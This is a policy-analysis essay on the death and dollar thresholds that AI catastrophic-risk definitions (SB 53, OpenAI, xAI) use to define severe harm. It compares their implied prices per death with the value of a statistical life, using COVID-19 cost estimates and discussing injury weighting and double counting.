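| Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008 | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion | $1 million |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 100 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| xAI, August 2025 | 100 deaths | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as enacted, and xAI in December 2025 | 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
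| OpenAI, governance framework | 50 deaths | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure | None |

### The value of a statistical life

Governments already compare deaths with money when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, using a figure called the value of a statistical life. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $142 for a measure that lowers their chance of dying this year by one in 100,000. On average the measure saves one of them, and together they would pay $14.2 million for it, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million.

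The term "value of a statistical life" misleads people into thinking that officials have put a price on a person. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says that it estimates only how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, and does not place a dollar value on individual lives. It once proposed the term "value of mortality risk" instead.

Economists estimate the figure mainly by comparing wages or by asking people in surveys what they would pay to reduce their risk of death. If two jobs are alike except that one has an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,420 more, the workers who take it are accepting extra pay equivalent to $14.2 million per death. Real jobs also differ in skill, industry and region, so researchers have to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of danger. The EPA's estimate has long been based on 22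 studies from 1974 to 1991, of which 17 used wages and five used surveys.

The results vary widely. From 2004 to 2008, the EPA's air office used a range of $1 million to $10 million, at 2000 prices (EPA 2024, guidelines appendix). The bottom of the range came from a review of 33 wage studies and the top from a review of 43. Careful researchers with similar data therefore disagreed by a factor of ten, as large as the gap between the 2008 benchmark and the draft of SB 53.

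The current American figure for the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million, for analyses with a base year of 2025. It comes from the page for the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026. The department has raised the figure every year since 2012, when it was $9.1 million, to keep up with prices and real incomes.

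SB 53's rate is about 1.4 times the official value of $14.2 million per death, the July draft's is about 0.7 times, and OpenAI's is about seven times. When the rate is above the official value, the money figure is harder to reach than the casualty figure. Fifty deaths are worth $710 million at the official value, so SB 53 requires somewhat more harm when the loss is property. OpenAI's definition covers an event that causes 2,000 deaths, but an event that mainly causes financial loss has to reach $200 billion, which is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths.

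The 2008 rate looks far too low by comparison partly because it was meant for the whole world. Average income in the United States is about six times the global average. If the value of a statistical life were proportional to income, the global figure would be about $2.4 million, which is not far above $1 million given how uncertain all these estimates are.

The comparison also changes over time. The official value has grown by about 3.5 percent a year since 2012 and would pass $20 million around 2035 at that pace, while SB 53's figures stay the same. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would let officials raise its thresholds for computing power and company revenue, partly to account for inflation, but not its thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

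There are reasons to doubt that any of these values should apply to catastrophes. The wage studies cover small risks that working-age adults accept in return for pay, whereas victims of an attack have not agreed to the risk, and some are children. A thousand deaths in one city in one week may also be worse than a thousand across a country in a year, because hospitals fail and whole families die. However, a threshold applies to the risk before an attack. Righetti's estimate of about 12,000 additional deaths a year from deliberate epidemics is roughly 1.5 per million people worldwide, and the official value is meant for small changes in risk like this.

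### When the rate changes the ranking

Setting a dollar value per death lets us rank a dirty bomb against a chemical attack. Suppose the bomb causes $1 billion in damage and kills nobody, while the chemical attack kills 60 people and damages nothing. The two are equally bad at about $16.7 million per death. The bomb is worse at the official $14.2 million, which values the 60 deaths at $852 million, but the chemical attack is worse at SB 53's $20 million, which values them at $1.2 billion.

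If the bomb caused $10 billion in losses, which is within the range analysts have modelled, the two events would be equally bad only if each death were valued at $167 million, and the bomb would be worse at every rate in the table. The choice of rate therefore matters only when the events are of roughly similar size. It hardly matters for a severe pandemic, which would exceed every casualty and money threshold in these definitions.

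### An "or" that sets no price

These definitions may have been written without comparing deaths with money. An "or" test needs only two separate judgements, that 50 casualties are enough to worry about and that $1 billion in damage is too. It doesn't require deciding how much damage is as bad as one death.

SB 53's history supports this reading. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists more than ten ways amendments had narrowed the bill. It contains no discussion of how much a death is worth, although the implied dollar value per death had doubled in two months. Most likely, legislators wanted to cover smaller attacks and saw no reason to change the round figure of $1 billion. The same two thresholds also apply to cyberattacks and to models that escape control, where losses may usually be financial.

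An "or" test also differs mathematically from a true exchange rate because it never adds deaths and damage into one total.

| Event | Meets SB 53's harm figures? | Total at $14.2 million per death |
|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths, no damage | Yes | $724 million |
| No deaths, $1.1 billion in property damage | Yes | $1.1 billion |
| 45 deaths and $900 million in property damage | No | $1.54 billion |

The event in the last row does the most harm by this measure and is the only one not covered. At the rate SB 53 implies, an event could do almost twice as much harm as the threshold requires and still fall short of both figures. This is a defect, but a small one for a law that mostly requires assessments and disclosure, because a cautious developer would treat an event so close to both figures as covered.

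A drafter can also pair a death toll with a dollar loss because the two tend to occur together. Bostrom and Ćirković gave an influenza pandemic as their example of an event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, which works out to $1 million per death. COVID-19 later caused an estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in its first two years, and one estimate of the world's lost output is $13.8 trillion, or about $930,000 per death. The $1 million figure may therefore describe the effects of a pandemic fairly well without being anyone's view of what a life is worth. A pair based on dirty bombs would have a far higher dollar figure per death, since those bombs can cause billions of dollars in losses and kill very few people.

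Anyone who weighs deaths against money needs an exchange rate between them, and the FRONTIER Act's independent reviewers would need one to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. If the benefits are faster drug development and higher productivity, and the risk is a chemical attack, the reviewers must compare lives with money. The bill sets no rate, so two reviewers with the same evidence could reach opposite verdicts because one valued a death at $10 million and the other at $100 million.

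### What COVID-19 cost

COVID-19 is the best test of a single scale because it caused many kinds of harm at once and economists have estimated that harm many times. Anthropic collects several of these estimates in the notes to its February 2026 risk report, but they cover different things over different periods.

| What it counts | Place and period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output, UN forecast from 2020 | World, 2020–21 | Nearly $8.5 trillion |
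| Lost output, International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast from October 2020 | World, 2020–21 | $11 trillion |
| The same forecast over a longer period | World, 2020–25 | $28 trillion |
| Lost output, IMF figures from 2022 | World, up to 2024 | $13.8 trillion |
| Future productivity and earnings lost through school disruption | World | $10 trillion to $17 trillion |
| Economic damage plus the value of lost health and life | United States | $16 trillion (range $10 trillion to $22 trillion) |

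The 2020 forecasts were made before anyone knew how well vaccines would work, which may explain why the IMF's later figure is so much lower than its earlier $28 trillion. All the output figures measure the gap between what the world produced, or was likely to produce, and what economists had expected before the pandemic, so they do not include the deaths themselves.

The American estimate does include them, and it exceeds the IMF's later figure for lost output in the entire world. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, produced it by updating a 2020 calculation by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers. Their total was also $16 trillion, but the think tank found less economic damage than they had projected and more harm to mental health, so the two totals match partly by luck. A company that recorded only the total would have missed how much its parts had changed.

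Cutler and Summers valued each death at $7 million, about half of today's official figure. The choice of value matters even more for worldwide totals. The next table shows two counts of COVID-19 deaths, each multiplied by three values: the 2008 rate, the American value scaled to global income, and the unscaled American value.

| Deaths | At $1 million | At $2.4 million | At $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
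| 7 million (reported) | $7 trillion | $17 trillion | $99 trillion |
| 14.9 million (excess deaths, 2020–21) | $15 trillion | $36 trillion | $212 trillion |

Adding the $13.8 trillion in lost output brings the total to between about $21 trillion and $225 trillion. Deaths make up a third of the lower total and 94 percent of the higher one. An analyst could honestly describe the pandemic as mainly an economic disaster or as overwhelmingly a loss of life, depending mostly on a single multiplier.

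Whether COVID-19 meets the 2008 benchmark also depends on which count is used. Reported deaths fall short of 10 million, but the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths exceeds it. The Economist's 2022 estimate of excess deaths was 7 million to 13 million, a range that includes the benchmark. The UN's forecast of lost output is too low to meet the benchmark, while all three IMF figures are high enough. These differences don't matter for a threshold of 50 casualties, but if the top tier were set at "a pandemic like COVID-19", evaluators would disagree about whether COVID-19 itself belonged in it.

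### Injuries counted as deaths

SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death and does not define "serious". The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) values preventing a serious injury at 10.5 percent of preventing a death, a severe one at 26.6 percent and a critical one at 59.3 percent. Preventing 51 serious injuries would therefore be worth about $76 million at today's value, against $724 million for preventing 51 deaths, yet an attack that caused either would meet the law's threshold.

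How a definition counts injuries matters most for chemical weapons, because the chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database injured more than 14 people for each one they killed. Counting injuries and deaths equally makes such attacks look much closer to the deadliest weapons than counting only deaths does. But ignoring injuries would sometimes be worse than counting them equally. A count of deaths leaves out the many survivors of Bhopal who had permanent disabilities.

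Weighting each injury by severity would be more accurate, but a developer would then have to forecast both how many people an attack might hurt and how badly. Counting injuries and deaths equally is acceptable when a definition only decides which risks a company must assess, because it errs toward including too many. It works badly for ranking weapons or deciding how much to spend on protecting against each. A rough rule that ten serious injuries equal one death would be easy to apply and much closer to the department's scale.

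### Property, output and double counting

Almost none of COVID-19's economic cost was damage to property. Factories, shops and aircraft stood idle but undamaged. A law that counts only deaths and damaged or lost property would have covered such a pandemic because of its deaths, but would have excluded most of the trillions in lost output.

A smaller outbreak would show the gap. Suppose someone releases a pathogen, a city closes for a month, and the outbreak leaves 40 people dead or seriously ill and costs $5 billion in lost output. Neither of SB 53's thresholds clearly covers this. Closing early prevented deaths but reduced output, and the law treats the lower death toll as a smaller harm without counting the lost output. OpenAI's older definition refers to "economic damage", which plainly includes lost output, but its threshold is far above $5 billion.

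Counting everything creates the opposite problem, because the same loss can be counted more than once. If an attack wrecks a factory, the company loses the building, its future profits from the factory and some of its share price. The share price falls because investors expect lower profits, so adding all three would count part of the loss twice or even three times. California's exclusion of lost equity value avoids the most obvious double counting. Adding a victim's lost earnings to the value of a statistical life also counts some of the earnings twice, because that value is based on what people will pay to avoid dying, which partly reflects the income they expect to enjoy.

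Lost schooling during COVID-19 lowers what pupils earn as adults. Most of that loss will fall after the IMF's period ends, so adding it to the IMF's figure for lost output involves little double counting. Adding the global output figure to the American total would count the American share twice, because the American total already includes it.

### Many small incidents and unequal places

SB 53 counts only the harm from a single incident. If 100 attackers each used a model's help to seriously injure ten people, the total would be 1,000 casualties, 20 times the law's threshold of 50, but no single attack would reach that threshold. A measure of expected harm per year would include all 1,000 casualties.

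OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is inconsistent about whether to add up harm from separate events. It describes the danger behind its High level for biology and chemistry as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known weapons, a harm that accumulates. But its definition of severe harm does not say whether the thousands of casualties must come from one event or can be added up over several years of attacks.

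Limiting a legal definition to single incidents helps keep ordinary crime out of the category. Without that limit, fraud committed with a model's help might pass $1 billion in a year through thousands of small thefts, and a developer would have to treat it as a catastrophe. A definition could instead require that incidents share a cause and fall within a set period, such as the same model and the same method within 12 months. This would include a series of chemical attacks and still exclude most unrelated crimes, but it would be harder to prove that a case met the definition.

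Money figures also have a geographical bias. A billion dollars of property may be a few blocks of a rich financial district or a large part of a poor city. An attack that ruined the livelihoods of a million people in a low-income country could therefore fall below the billion-dollar figure, while a week-long closure in Manhattan might exceed it if lost output counted. The casualty figure of 50 people doesn't have this bias, because SB 53 counts people equally wherever they live. But converting deaths into money can bring the bias back, because the value of a statistical life rises with income. An analyst who applied this consistently would value a death in a poor country at a small fraction of one in the United States. Using one value for everyone avoids this, but that value wouldn't reflect what people in poorer countries can pay to reduce their risks.

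Deaths and economic losses can also be expressed as shares of population and income instead of in dollars. A 2023 paper by the economists Rachel Glennerster, Christopher Snyder and Brandon Tan cites estimates that the 1918 influenza killed 2 percent of the world's population and reduced output by 6 percent. Excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 were about 0.2 percent of the world's population, and the UN expected output to shrink by 3.2 percent in 2020. By these figures, the 1918 pandemic was about ten times as deadly but reduced output only about twice as much. People stayed at home far more in 2020 than in 1918, which saved lives and cost money, so comparing the two pandemics by deaths or output alone would be misleading.

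### Separate scales for separate losses

A policy could require deaths, injuries, property damage and lost output to be reported separately instead of converted to one scale. The UK's risk register, for example, scores human welfare and the economy separately. Each loss keeps its natural unit, so a dispute over the value of a life can't change the count of deaths. Mass disruption also gets its own scale, whereas on a shared one it would look negligible next to pandemics.

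Readers may ignore an effect that has no money value attached. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of a rule on air pollution from gas turbines. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency said its old method had conveyed more certainty than it should, and that it would still quantify the reduction in emissions while it looked for other techniques. Critics replied that the agency had valued human life at zero dollars. The economist Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, told Newsday that abandoning it would undermine the rationale for all health and safety regulation.

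The EPA is right that a single dollar figure can hide enormous uncertainty, as the COVID-19 totals do. Viscusi's objection is stronger in practice, because the costs of a regulation still appear in dollars and a benefit without a price is easy to leave out of the comparison. The same could happen with AI. A company knows what a filter costs and how many legitimate users it blocks. If the deaths it might prevent are reported separately, in a different unit, the company may reject the filter without weighing them against its cost. Reporting expected deaths would reduce that danger more than reporting a less direct measure, such as tonnes of pollution or scores on a biology test.

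Separate scales for deaths and money also imply an exchange rate between them once they share levels. If a company requires its strictest safeguards for an expected loss of either 1,000 lives or $50 billion, it is treating one death as equal to $50 million. The UK's register also implies exchange rates, though unintended ones. Dividing the lower bound of each cost band by the lower bound of the matching death band gives about £1 million per death in the lowest band and about £10 million in the highest, because the cost bands rise faster than the death bands.

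A company can avoid this only by using different safeguards for different kinds of loss. For a risk of mass disruption, it might monitor use and share warnings with port and city authorities. For a risk of mass death, it might restrict who can use the model at all. But both programmes draw on the same staff and testing budget, so in dividing them the company again has to judge how large a financial loss deserves as much effort as one death. Publishing that rate, even as a wide range, would at least let outsiders see and challenge the judgement.
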